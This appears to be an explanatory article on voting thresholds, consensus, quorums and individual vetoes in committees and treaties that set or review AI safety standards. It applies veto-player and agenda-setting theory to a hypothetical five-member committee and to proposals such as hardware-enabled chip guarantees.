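# Voting rules, consensus and individual vetoes in bodies that set or review AI safety standards

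## What a decision rule is and which AI bodies need one

A decision rule determines which combinations of votes or objections produce a decision. Criminal juries in many countries must agree on a verdict, while parliaments mostly pass laws by majority. Committees that write safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and boards that judge whether a particular AI model is safe enough to release, also need to settle how many members have to agree and whether any one of them can block the rest. The choice affects the pace of the work and also its content, because a member whose consent is necessary can ask for something in return.

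### Setting standards and reviewing releases

A body that sets standards writes general requirements for many systems, including systems not yet built. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. The ISO/IEC (2026) procedural rules give each country one vote there. European standards organisations do similar work to support the EU's AI Act.

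Treaty conferences set standards for states. The parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Companies can also write standards for themselves. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with other large AI developers on a standards body modelled on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

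A body that reviews releases has the narrower task of deciding whether a particular model, with its particular safeguards, may be released now. One example inside a laboratory is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigations and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A review board can also be outside the company. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest in *How to design an AI ethics board* that one external board could contract with several companies and build up expertise that way.

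The planned Standards Authority may test models itself as well as write standards. Its founders were still discussing this, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of The Information's reporting.

### Thresholds and quorums in a committee of five

A hypothetical committee has five members with one vote each. A and B come from AI companies, C from a government testing institute, D from a university and E from a consumer organisation. They are considering a proposal to require developers to give outside testers thirty days with a new model before releasing it. The stringency of a standard is how much it requires of those it covers, so a sixty-day rule would be more stringent and a ten-day rule less.

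The simplest decision rules set a threshold of *k* yes votes out of *n* members. If everybody votes, *n* − *k* + 1 members can block by voting no. With five members, a simple majority means *k* = 3 and unanimity means *k* = 5. A qualified majority rule requires a set share of votes above one half, and some bodies also weight the votes by population or membership. The Council of the EU, for example, adopts most laws with at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

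A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision that the others support. A unanimity rule gives every member a veto. A charter can also give a veto to particular members, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council. In a body of five members who each vote yes or no, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of votes, and decision rules differ in how many of these adopt the proposal.

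| Rule | Yes votes needed | Who can block | Combinations that adopt, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 | any three members | 16 |
| Simple majority, with a veto for E | 3, including E | E alone, or any three members | 11 |
| Four-fifths majority | 4 | any two members | 6 |
| Unanimity | 5 | any one member | 1 |

In a five-member body that decides by simple majority, giving member E a veto removes only the five combinations in which three or four others agree without E. Requiring unanimity instead removes fifteen. These counts don't reflect how likely each combination is, and members who agree on most things will often reach unanimity.

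A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count, and it can greatly change how many votes a proposal needs. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, decides by a majority of the members present. If the committee of five did the same, a quorum of three would let two members adopt the thirty-day rule, while a quorum of five would let any member block it by not attending. Schuett and colleagues warn that a majority requirement or quorum set too high "could bias the board towards inaction". The *Guidance on Decision-Making* of The Open Group, a computing-standards consortium, sets no quorum and gives each company one vote. It requires 75 per cent of the votes cast, so a proposal passes by three votes to one but fails by three to two.

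At ISO and IEC, a draft standard passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. If all five members of the imaginary committee were participating members, a draft would pass with a vote of four to one and fail with a vote of three to two. If two members abstained and the rest split two to one, the draft would meet the two-thirds requirement but exceed the one-quarter limit, so a single opponent with a technical objection would block it.

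### Two meanings of consensus

Consensus is harder to express as a vote count. ISO/IEC define it as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and add that it need not imply unanimity. Mark Nottingham, an engineer with long experience of internet standards, notes that the EU's regulation on standardisation uses the same wording and that US government policy has a similar definition.

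Suppose E thinks the thirty-day rule is too weak and keeps objecting at minuted meetings. Under the ISO/IEC procedure, the committee's leadership first judges whether the objection comes from an important part of the concerned interests. If it does not, the leadership records the objection and the work continues. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but need not succeed. The rule book states that a sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". E can appeal, and a chair who doubts whether consensus exists may use a two-thirds vote. Much of the power therefore belongs to whoever judges that consensus exists, and E's influence depends on whom that person considers important.

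The weapons convention uses the same word for a much stricter rule. It has 128 parties, and opposition from even one participating country can prevent agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. At the review conference of November 2026, around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and the conference settled for a two-year process to develop an instrument whose legal status remains open. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution, according to a Red Cross statement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The General Assembly decides by majority. The difference in outcomes may not be due to the voting rules alone, since such a resolution creates no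 treaty obligations and a government gives up little by supporting one.

### What a veto protects

A veto preserves the default outcome, which is what holds if the body decides nothing, so its effect depends on what the default is. Suppose the committee of five votes under unanimity on whether company A may release its new model. If the default is no release, E's refusal keeps the model back. Suppose the same five people then vote on the thirty-day testing rule, again under unanimity. Each member has the same power as in the first vote, but the default is now that no such rule exists. A's refusal therefore blocks a safeguard, and companies go on releasing models without the thirty days of testing.

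The same logic applies to repeal. Once the thirty-day rule is in force, E alone can stop A and B from shortening the period.

When a board must act to stop a release, requiring its directors to be unanimous would make release more likely. Under a plan that OpenAI published in December 2023, executives would make the safety decisions and the board could reverse them (The Star, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, 2023). Once executives have approved a model under such an arrangement, release is the default. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* started from the opposite default. The company would not deploy a model that reached its "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

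A charter that states only that "decisions require unanimity" does not settle whom the rule favours. If the planned Standards Authority both wrote standards and cleared models, and each company could veto any decision, any company could block a rival's model or a new requirement on its own model.

### Formal and practical vetoes

A formal veto comes from a body's written rules, though it sometimes has to be calculated from vote shares. The International Monetary Fund requires 85 per cent of weighted votes to amend its articles or change members' quotas. Only the United States has a large enough share to block such decisions alone, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a literature review that the research organisation itself calls rough. Written rules can also limit when a veto may be used. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*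 (2026) proposes binding vetoes that universities, funders and conferences could use against harmful AI research. They could use these vetoes only when research met a predefined threshold, such as credible military integration, and those affected could appeal.

Members have a practical veto when they control something the committee cannot do without. Under the ISO/IEC rules for starting a new standard, for example, two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve the project, and in a small committee at least four of those in favour must also nominate experts to work on it. If all five members of the imaginary committee voted yes but two nominated no experts, the project would still fail. The rules allow a second ballot to collect more commitments, and they make an exception for fields where very few countries have the expertise.

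Money and information work in a similar way. Schuett and colleagues note that a company that funds its own review board can use the funding as leverage, and that it can withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents. The effect of withholding information also depends on the default outcome. If A may not release a model without the committee's approval, A only hurts itself by withholding test results. If A may release the model unless the committee objects in time, withholding them can have the same effect as a vote for release.

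Members can also withhold their participation. Forethought tentatively suggests that the International Seabed Authority lost the United States as a member because developing countries would not accept weighted voting. An AI company that leaves a voluntary body also withdraws its models, whatever the charter provides. The term *veto player* is therefore often useful. It means any person or body whose agreement is needed, by formal rule or in practice, to change the default outcome. Lowering a threshold from five votes to three removes formal vetoes but not practical ones.

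### Binding and advisory boards

A binding board's decision takes effect unless an agreed procedure overrides it, while an advisory board makes recommendations that someone else can reject. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company's leadership could approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with oversight from a committee of the board of directors. The group had no formal power to stop a release, even if its members were unanimous.

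Schuett and colleagues argue that a contract can make an external board's decisions binding on a company, but that making an internal board's decisions binding is very difficult and perhaps impossible. Even with a contract, the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores the board is contractual liability. The parties must also agree on when the company may override a decision. One option is to let the company's directors override it if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. When the three authors wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only AI ethics board they knew of with binding powers, and those powers covered content moderation, not the release of models.

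Advisory boards can apply pressure in other ways, by publishing their advice or through members' resignations. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Resigning can embarrass a company, but each member can do it only once, and the board loses its most determined critics.

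### Three positions and what divides them

Advocates of individual vetoes think a member who sees a serious danger should be able to stop the others. Advocates of consensus without a veto want the body to hear and answer every substantial objection, but would then let it proceed even if some members still object. Advocates of majority votes, or of one accountable decision-maker, want someone to decide on time and take responsibility for the result.

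Existing organisations have not converged on a single decision rule. After the Second World War, about 45 per cent of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting, according to figures Forethought takes from a dataset of 266 organisations. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whose work Forethought summarises, explain the variety as a trade-off. A higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach, because more members must agree, but it reduces the risk of members being exploited, because the body can outvote fewer of them.

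The trade-off covers speed well, but it counts only the burdens on members. Safety decisions also affect people outside the body, so the stringency of the standard matters too. A veto may lower a standard to what the least willing member will accept, or raise it to satisfy the most worried one. A board that reviews individual models can also make errors, either by approving a dangerous model (a false approval) or by refusing a safe one (a false rejection). A rule that makes one error rarer will usually make the other more common. The remaining disagreement is about whether a veto works in practice, since a company that grants one in its own charter may be able to amend the charter, replace the member or release the model anyway.

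## How veto players limit what a committee can change

Even a veto that no company can evade blocks only some of the changes a committee could otherwise make to the default. How many it blocks depends on who holds the veto and where the default lies. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) developed the standard theory of this in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, which compares the capacity of presidential systems, parliaments and coalition governments to change policy. He treats each as a set of veto players, and the same reasoning applies to a committee on AI standards.

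### Ideal points and the win set

Tsebelis assumes that each player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and that it prefers policies closer to that point and is indifferent between policies equally far from it. If a vote concerns two matters, such as the sizes of the defence and social security budgets, the policies a player likes exactly as much as the default form a circle around its ideal point, and the player prefers any policy inside the circle to the default. The win set is all the proposals that could defeat the default under a given decision rule.

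The imaginary committee of five is now choosing how many weeks outside testers should have with a new model before its release. A wants 2 weeks, B wants 4, C wants 5, D wants 7 and E wants 9. The default is the existing rule of one week.

A would accept up to three weeks, because 3 is as far from its ideal point of 2 as the default of 1 is. In general, a member with ideal point *p* accepts anything between the default *d* and 2*p* − *d*, the point equally far from *p* on the other side. This example assumes that an indifferent member votes yes, which affects only the end points.

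| Member | Weeks wanted | Accepts if the default is 1 | Accepts if the default is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (company) | 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 8 |
| B (company) | 4 | 1 to 7 | 0 to 8 |
| C (government institute) | 5 | 1 to 9 | 2 to 8 |
| D (university) | 7 | 1 to 13 | 6 to 8 |
| E (consumer organisation) | 9 | 1 to 17 | 8 to 10 |

With the default at one week, unanimity allows only results between one and three weeks, since A would reject anything higher. Treaty researchers call this pull towards the least willing member the law of the least ambitious programme. A simple majority allows anything from one to nine weeks, because C, D and E all accept nine.

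If the default is eight weeks, a unanimity requirement allows no change, because E wants a longer period and the other four want a shorter one. Under majority voting, A, B and C can loosen the rule by shortening the period to as little as two weeks.

Tsebelis uses the size of the win set to measure how easily a body can change policy. A small win set rules out large changes, and members may not bother with a small one if changing a standard takes a lot of effort. A large win set allows change but does not guarantee it. Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players*, a book-length version of the theory, that many veto players with distant views are enough to keep policy stable, while a body with few veto players may or may not change anything.

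### Why more veto players make change harder

Suppose E alone decides and the default is one week. E can choose anything, and will choose nine weeks. If C must also agree, the committee can adopt anything up to nine weeks. Adding B as a veto player lowers the limit to seven, and adding A lowers it to three. Adding a veto player can shrink the win set but never enlarge it, because any proposal that satisfies the larger group must also satisfy the smaller one. This is Tsebelis's first proposition, and it holds however many issues are under discussion.

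The distance between veto players also affects how much a committee can change. In the same example, with E and one other veto player, the upper limit is nine weeks if the other player wants five, seven weeks if it wants four and three weeks if it wants two. Tsebelis's second proposition is that moving veto players further apart along the same line can shrink the win set or leave it unchanged, but never enlarges it. If E wanted twenty weeks instead of nine, unanimity would still allow only one to three weeks from a default of one week.

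Giving D a veto too would change nothing. D wants seven weeks, which lies between A's two and E's nine, so D prefers any proposal that both A and E prefer to the default. Tsebelis calls this absorption. His 1995 article applied the rule to players with identical positions, and *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) extended it to any player whose ideal point lies within the span of the other players' ideal points.

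A new veto player whose position lies between those of existing veto players would not block a proposal they all prefer to the default. On a single scale, the midpoint between the default and a proposal separates the players who prefer the default from those who prefer the proposal. If every existing veto player prefers the proposal and a newcomer does not, the newcomer must be on the other side of that midpoint from all of them, so it cannot lie between them. With two or more issues, a line or plane through the midpoint separates the two groups in the same way.

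So A and E absorb B, C and D, and a five-member committee that requires unanimity can change only as much as a committee of just A and E. Counting vetoes can therefore be misleading. Ten veto players who all want between four and six weeks could agree on more changes than A and E could. Appointing an independent expert with a veto has no effect in the model if the expert's view falls between those of the existing veto players, although it may look like a strong safeguard in the charter.

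In France, for example, Tsebelis counts a president who belongs to the same majority as the government as absorbed, so the president's power to refuse to sign government ordinances has no effect. But when a right-wing majority governed under the Socialist president François Mitterrand, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

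The European Union, by contrast, reduced its number of veto players. For years a political agreement had made unanimity the norm among governments in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act, which Tsebelis says was signed in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting, and the member states passed hundreds of laws to complete the single market within five years. The case fits the theory but is weak evidence alone, because governments that agree to give up their vetoes may already want the laws that follow. Later researchers have tested the theory statistically on larger sets of laws.

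### Which defaults a veto protects

Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, once gave a veto to a single member, the United States. According to Forethought, important decisions required the votes of the United States plus another 12.5 per cent, which meant some European support. After sixty days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which could be met without European support, so the Europeans together could only delay a decision.

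In the committee of five, with the default at one week, giving A a veto on top of majority rule shrinks the win set from 1–9 to 1–3, the same as under unanimity. Giving E a veto changes nothing, since E already accepts everything the majority could adopt. With the default at eight weeks, A's veto changes nothing, while E's veto prevents A, B and C from loosening the rule.

Political scientists use "the core" to mean the set of defaults that no proposal can defeat. The unanimity core contains every policy that the members cannot unanimously agree to replace. In the example, it runs from 2 to 9, because raising a rule in that range makes A worse off and lowering it makes E worse off.

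| Decision rule | Possible results if the default is 1 | Possible results if the default is 8 | Defaults that cannot change (the core) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 1 to 9 | 2 to 8 | 5 only |
| Simple majority, with a veto for A | 1 to 3 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 5 |
| Simple majority, with a veto for E | 1 to 9 | no change | 5 to 9 |
| Four-fifths majority | 1 to 7 | 6 to 8 | 4 to 7 |
| Unanimity | 1 to 3 | no change | 2 to 9 |

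A's veto thus locks in existing rules of between two and five weeks, and E's veto locks in those of between five and nine. E cannot use the veto to raise a lax standard, but once a majority has raised the standard to, say, seven weeks, the majority cannot lower it without E's consent. People who want strict AI standards would therefore gain little from giving a consumer organisation a veto in a new body with no standards yet, and more from giving it one in a body with strict standards that companies want to relax.

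A veto favours the default, whether or not the default is safe. Tsebelis declines to say whether policy stability is good, because people who dislike the status quo will want a body that can change it quickly, while people who like it will not. He gives civil rights as a case where commitment to an existing policy is desirable.

He also notes that "default solution" is a more accurate term than "status quo", because a failure to agree does not always preserve the existing policy. Suppose the committee has an eight-week rule that will expire unless the members renew it, and the one-week rule would then return. The default is now one week, even though the eight-week rule is still in force. Under unanimity, A can refuse to renew, and the members can agree on three weeks at most. Under a simple majority, C, D and E can renew the eight-week rule, because C prefers eight weeks to one. An expiry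 date can therefore let one member end a strict rule that a unanimity requirement would otherwise protect.

### When a veto player is a group

Many veto players are groups that take their own votes. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which deals with deep-sea mining, has several chambers made up of different groups of states. Forethought reports that some decisions need the support of two-thirds of the council and a majority of each chamber. Each chamber is then a collective veto player, and what it will accept depends partly on how much its members agree with each other.

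Suppose a national delegation of three experts votes by majority on two matters at once, the number of weeks of testing and the number of outside testers. If all three experts want the existing rule, the delegation will reject every change. If they disagree, and the existing rule lies in the middle of the triangle formed by their ideal points, any two of them can find a compromise between their positions that both prefer to the existing rule. The delegation might therefore accept changes in three different directions, so disagreement among its experts makes it more open to change.

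Tsebelis measures this cohesion with a concept from voting theory called the yolk. With two issues, a median line has a majority of the group's members on it or to one side, and also a majority on it or to the other side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If its radius is *r* and the default lies at a distance *d* from its centre, every proposal that a majority of the group would accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. An individual's yolk has radius zero. Tsebelis's third proposition is that a collective veto player with a larger yolk, and so less cohesion, leaves more room for change. With only one issue, this effect disappears if the group has an odd number of members, because the majority then votes as the middle member would.

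Cohesion among members reduces what a committee can change by simple majority but increases what it can change by qualified majority. In the committee of five, a four-fifths majority can raise a one-week rule to at most seven weeks, because it needs B's vote as well as those of C, D and E. If B wanted five weeks, as C does, the maximum would be nine.

Alliances also create veto players that the charter does not mention. Tsebelis compares a parliament in which any three of five equal parties can form a majority with one in which the same three always govern together, so each of them can block the others. Likewise, if A, B and C promised to form majorities only with each other, A would gain a practical veto. The possible results from a one-week default would narrow from 1–9 to 1–3, with no change in the voting rules.

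Absences can have a similar effect if the rules require a majority of all members, not just of those present. The European Parliament needs such a majority to propose amendments under some procedures. Tsebelis calculates that if a quarter of the members are absent, an amendment needs two-thirds of those present, and if half are absent, it needs all of them. If a standards committee had the same rule, lenient members could easily protect a lax default by not attending.

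### The power to propose

The win set contains the results that are possible. Which one the committee chooses depends on who makes the proposal and whether anyone can amend it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied a body that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to voters. Their case was officials who want the largest possible budget and need a majority in a local referendum. If voters reject the proposal, a fall-back budget applies.

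Suppose that only one member of the committee of five may make a proposal and the others can only vote yes or no. With a one-week default and a simple majority, whichever member proposes can get exactly what it wants. E can get nine weeks with its own vote and those of C and D, although C is no better off than under the default. A can get two weeks, because all the others prefer two weeks to one. If members could keep offering alternatives instead, the result would move towards C's ideal point of five weeks, because five beats any other number in a majority vote.

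Under unanimity, the right to propose matters much less. A would propose two weeks, and any of the other four would propose three. With an eight-week default, no proposal could pass, so it would make no difference who made one. Tsebelis concludes that, in general, the agenda setter's power shrinks as the win set does. Replacing unanimity with majority voting would therefore transfer power to whoever drafts the text as well as to the majority, unless members could also amend it.

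Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that a worse default makes the proposer stronger. If E proposes and a majority decides, the highest number that C will accept is 10 minus the default. E can therefore get nine weeks if the default is one week, but only seven if it is three. Making the existing rule stricter makes the new rule laxer, because C loses less by voting no. A worse default also helps A when A is the proposer and the existing rule is strict. A can lower a default of six weeks to four, and a default of eight weeks to two.

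Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this on school budgets in Oregon, where spending above a legal limit required voters' approval. Each district's limit was based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6 per cent a year. Other things being equal, districts with lower limits should end up spending more, because their voters would face a worse outcome if they rejected the proposed budget. Romer and Rosenthal also warned that making US government programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years might strengthen the agencies that proposed them. By the same logic, an AI standard that expires every few years gives extra power to whoever drafts its replacement, if most members would dislike having no standard.

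Their model covers a single vote. If the committee can reject E's proposal of nine weeks and expect a better one next month, C has a reason to hold out for a number closer to five. An urgent deadline prevents the committee from waiting for another proposal, which again helps the proposer.

A veto without the right to propose is a limited power. Tsebelis traces this point to the Roman historian Livy, who described tribunes of the common people as having only "the right of protesting by their veto" while their opponents held executive power. A safety member who can veto a draft but has no say over its contents can preserve the default, but must wait for someone else to propose an improvement.

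### Bluffing, persuasion and package deals

The example simplifies in several ways, first by using a single scale. On that scale a five-week rule is stable under majority voting, because every alternative loses to it. Once a committee also decides how many testers to admit and what they may publish, a stable majority choice rarely exists. One majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. The order of votes can then determine the result, which gives further power to whoever controls it. Tsebelis's conclusions about adding veto players and absorption do not depend on the number of issues, so the model is more reliable about vetoes than about what a majority will choose.

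It also assumes that everyone knows what the others want. Ganghof (2003), in a critical review, distinguishes studies that assume the players' preferences from those that try to measure them. Members of a real committee also have reasons to mislead each other. Suppose unanimity applies, the default is one week and E makes the only proposal. If E knows that A wants two weeks, it will propose three. If A can convince E that it wants only a week and a half, E will believe that A would reject anything above two and will propose two weeks, which is what A really wants.

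Members may be unsure about the proposal as well. Lupia (1992) showed that in some conditions, when one body controls the agenda and voters are at all uncertain, voters have to choose between the status quo and the policy that body likes best. A technical standard that only the drafting company's engineers fully understand could put other committee members in a similar position.

The model also assumes that members learn nothing and their ideal points stay fixed, although committees on AI safety meet partly to look at evidence. If test results persuaded A that four weeks were necessary, unanimity would allow anything up to seven weeks from a one-week default, instead of only three. In this example, A's change of mind would matter as much as replacing unanimity with a four-fifths majority.

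The assumption that matters most for vetoes is that members cannot compensate one another. Logrolling, the trading of votes on different issues, is an obvious way round a veto, but Romer and Rosenthal leave it out. Tsebelis also excludes it, arguing that it could make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible.

Suppose the existing rule requires three weeks of testing and the committee must be unanimous to change it. A blocks any increase, so the rule cannot change. The other members then offer a package that raises the testing period to four weeks but gives companies longer to report serious incidents. The extra week of testing moves the rule one week further from what A wants, but A gains overall if it values the later reporting deadline as much as two weeks of testing. The rule also moves one week closer to what each of the other members wants, so they gain too if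 they object to the later deadline only as much as they would to losing half a week of testing. All five vote yes, although none has changed its view of testing. Whether the package makes anyone safer depends on how much the slower reporting matters, and the people the package affects most may have no vote.

Compensation also lets members use their vetoes to bargain. A may hold out for a later deadline even when it would have accepted a proposal without one, and it can delay a rule that all five members support until it gets a concession on something else. D's veto, which absorption makes redundant in the simple model, may become valuable because D can also ask for something in return for its vote. Members who expect to meet often may be more careful about making such demands, because they will need each other's votes later. But where side payments are possible, each additional veto adds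 another member the others may have to bargain with, even if that member's views on the standard fall in the middle.

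## The case for giving individual members a veto

Advocates of individual vetoes accept that each veto may add a member with whom the others have to bargain. They think the extra bargaining is worthwhile when a wrong decision would be permanent, when the people voting are not the people at risk, or when an important member would otherwise refuse to join.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Suppose the committee of five must approve company A's new model before A can release it. D believes the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the other four think D's evidence is weak. If D blocks the release and is wrong, A loses some months of sales and the committee can approve the model later. If the others outvote D and D is right, they can't reverse the harm. If A has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies. On this view,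 one well-founded objection should be enough to block a release, because the committee can correct a mistaken veto but not a mistaken approval. The argument does not require D to be right most of the time, although how often vetoes would block safe models also matters.

Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar case in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's plan of December 2023. He worried that the plan treated decisions to proceed and to halt alike, except that the board could reverse the executives' decisions. He wanted all four groups involved to approve any potentially risky release and any decision to continue development past a checkpoint. Each group would also have a "big red button" to stop work in an emergency until there had been time to consider the matter properly.

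His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. The engineers could advise against launching but could not prevent it, and the people who decided were under political pressure. A veto would have saved the shuttle only if the engineers had held it and been willing to use it under that pressure.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, would give the United States and China each a veto over some AI training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning any run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the calculations involved in training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues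 consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable and note that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

The same draft contains vetoes that could make an irreversible mistake more likely. The United States and China would be the initial members of an executive council, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. If that body wanted to lower the limits because training methods had improved, either government could stop it. The body's director-general could make urgent changes at once, but they would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them. The risk of irreversible harm, which is a reason to let inspectors veto a training run, is therefore also a reason not to let governments veto a tighter limit.

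### Majorities that do not bear the risk

A majority can include everyone who profits from a decision but no one endangered by it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* makes this argument about military and surveillance uses of AI research, and proposes that people who live under surveillance, or in regions where armies deploy autonomous weapons, should be able to block projects as well as comment on them. This would be fairer and would bring in people who know how the systems work in practice. The paper adds that voluntary restraint tends to fail because a university that refuses defence money loses it to competitors. A veto binding on all of them would remove that disadvantage.

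A small mathematical model accompanies the argument. If *n* organisations share responsibility and α is the probability that each additional one coordinates with the rest, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With six organisations and α = 0.95, that is about 13 per cent. The model then lets each organisation choose a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, with the payoff

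β(1 − *r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*²

where *r̄* is the average restraint of its competitors. The three terms represent the funding an organisation gains by being less restrained than others, the prestige it gains from restraint, and the cost of restraint. Using the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6), every organisation settles at *r* = γ/(2κ + β) = 0.15. When the model adds a veto, it simply sets enforceable responsibility at 100 per cent and restraint at whatever level the veto demands. It assumes that vetoes work, so it can't be evidence that they do.

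The proposed veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication. The triggers are fairly specific. In the sample rules for autonomous systems, research triggers the veto only if it applies directly to weapons without meaningful human control and meets at least one of three other conditions: a defence agency funded it, a defence organisation approached the researcher about using it, or the publication explicitly discusses weapons.

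*Dial E* rejects giving veto power to one person, who might act from bias, political motives or self-interest. Its sample charter for a university creates a committee of three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer, and requires five of the eight votes for a veto. The two community representatives would need three allies to block a project, so the other six members could reject every objection they made. The charter therefore protects people at risk less than the paper's argument requires. Giving the two representatives a joint veto would fit the argument better, but it would also concentrate power in the way the paper warns about.

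### Vetoes as a condition of joining

Some prospective members will not join a body that can bind them against their will. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used in training. One option is to relax the cap when a council of experts decides that this is safe. Finke expects governments to resist this option because they may disagree with the council about which risks matter most or how cautious to be. They would see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to sign. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if an agreement serves their security and economic interests.

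Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a similar judgement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposed project would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, explicitly to make the project feasible, so the US could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members, so neither the US nor the other countries could make them alone. The leaders of all the founding members would also have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, in case the US tried to take full control. This could give smaller members a practical veto over the project's operation, whatever their share of the votes.

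The proposal draws on Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States could block important decisions. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that countries can build a strategically important technology together. Intelsat shows that other countries can still be willing to join when one powerful member has a veto, but it doesn't show whether the US would have joined without one.

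A right to leave may be an alternative to a veto. Finke recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, after disclosing the events that prompted them, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. They would give four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a member could leave in time to stay ahead of a rival outside the treaty. Withdrawal frees only the state that leaves, whereas a veto prevents a rule from binding anyone. This difference matters less for the United States or China, because a treaty to limit frontier AI would achieve little if either left.

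### AI chips that need several signatures

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way to build vetoes into AI chips. Each chip would have a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, that checks computing jobs against a set of rules. The rules might, for example, prevent the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. To change the rules, chip owners would install new software carrying the cryptographic signatures of several "approvers", probably major states or groups of states.

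In the basic design, every approver must sign new rules. Under the alternative, *k*-of-*n* approval, new rules need *k* of *n* votes, and some states may have several votes. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a state would need four votes to block a change alone. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on enough votes to do so. Without them, the other states could adopt a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or could press a leading country to share its technology. A state might still accept *k*-of-*n* approval if it were unsure whether it would end up in the majority or as the target. Requiring every signature also has a drawback, because new restrictions must wait for the approver most willing to take risks.

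To make sure that everyone installs new rules, each version would expire after perhaps three months, and chips with expired rules would stop working. An approver could therefore eventually shut down the chips by refusing to sign the next version, and could threaten to do so to extract concessions. The threat would be especially dangerous if the approver had secretly found a way to bypass the restrictions on its own chips.

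Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting this threat by letting a majority of approvers extend the current version. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly prolonging the laxer ones in its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes that harder, but in a group of three it lets any two approvers extend the current version even if the third objects.

They also consider keeping the veto at full strength. AI development could then continue only if every major stakeholder consented. They say this might be justified because the consequences of AI development are global and possibly existential. A full veto would be more feasible if it applied only to chips for research and development. Chips that run existing models could follow a "baseline ruleset", a restricted set of permissions that remains in force when other rules expire.

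*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an earlier part of the same series, describes what the baseline might allow. Owners could run anything on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, if its outside connections were too slow for it to join a larger group. They could also run specific jobs that authorities had signed as safe, such as using a particular model with particular safeguards. The paper compares these permissions to a bill of rights. A hospital using an approved model could keep using it during a deadlock, so an approver would gain less by causing one.

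The baseline has its own irreversible risks. Authorities could not reliably force owners to update it, so a loophole, or permission for a model that later proved dangerous, might remain for good. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

### Containing hold-outs, capture and deadlock

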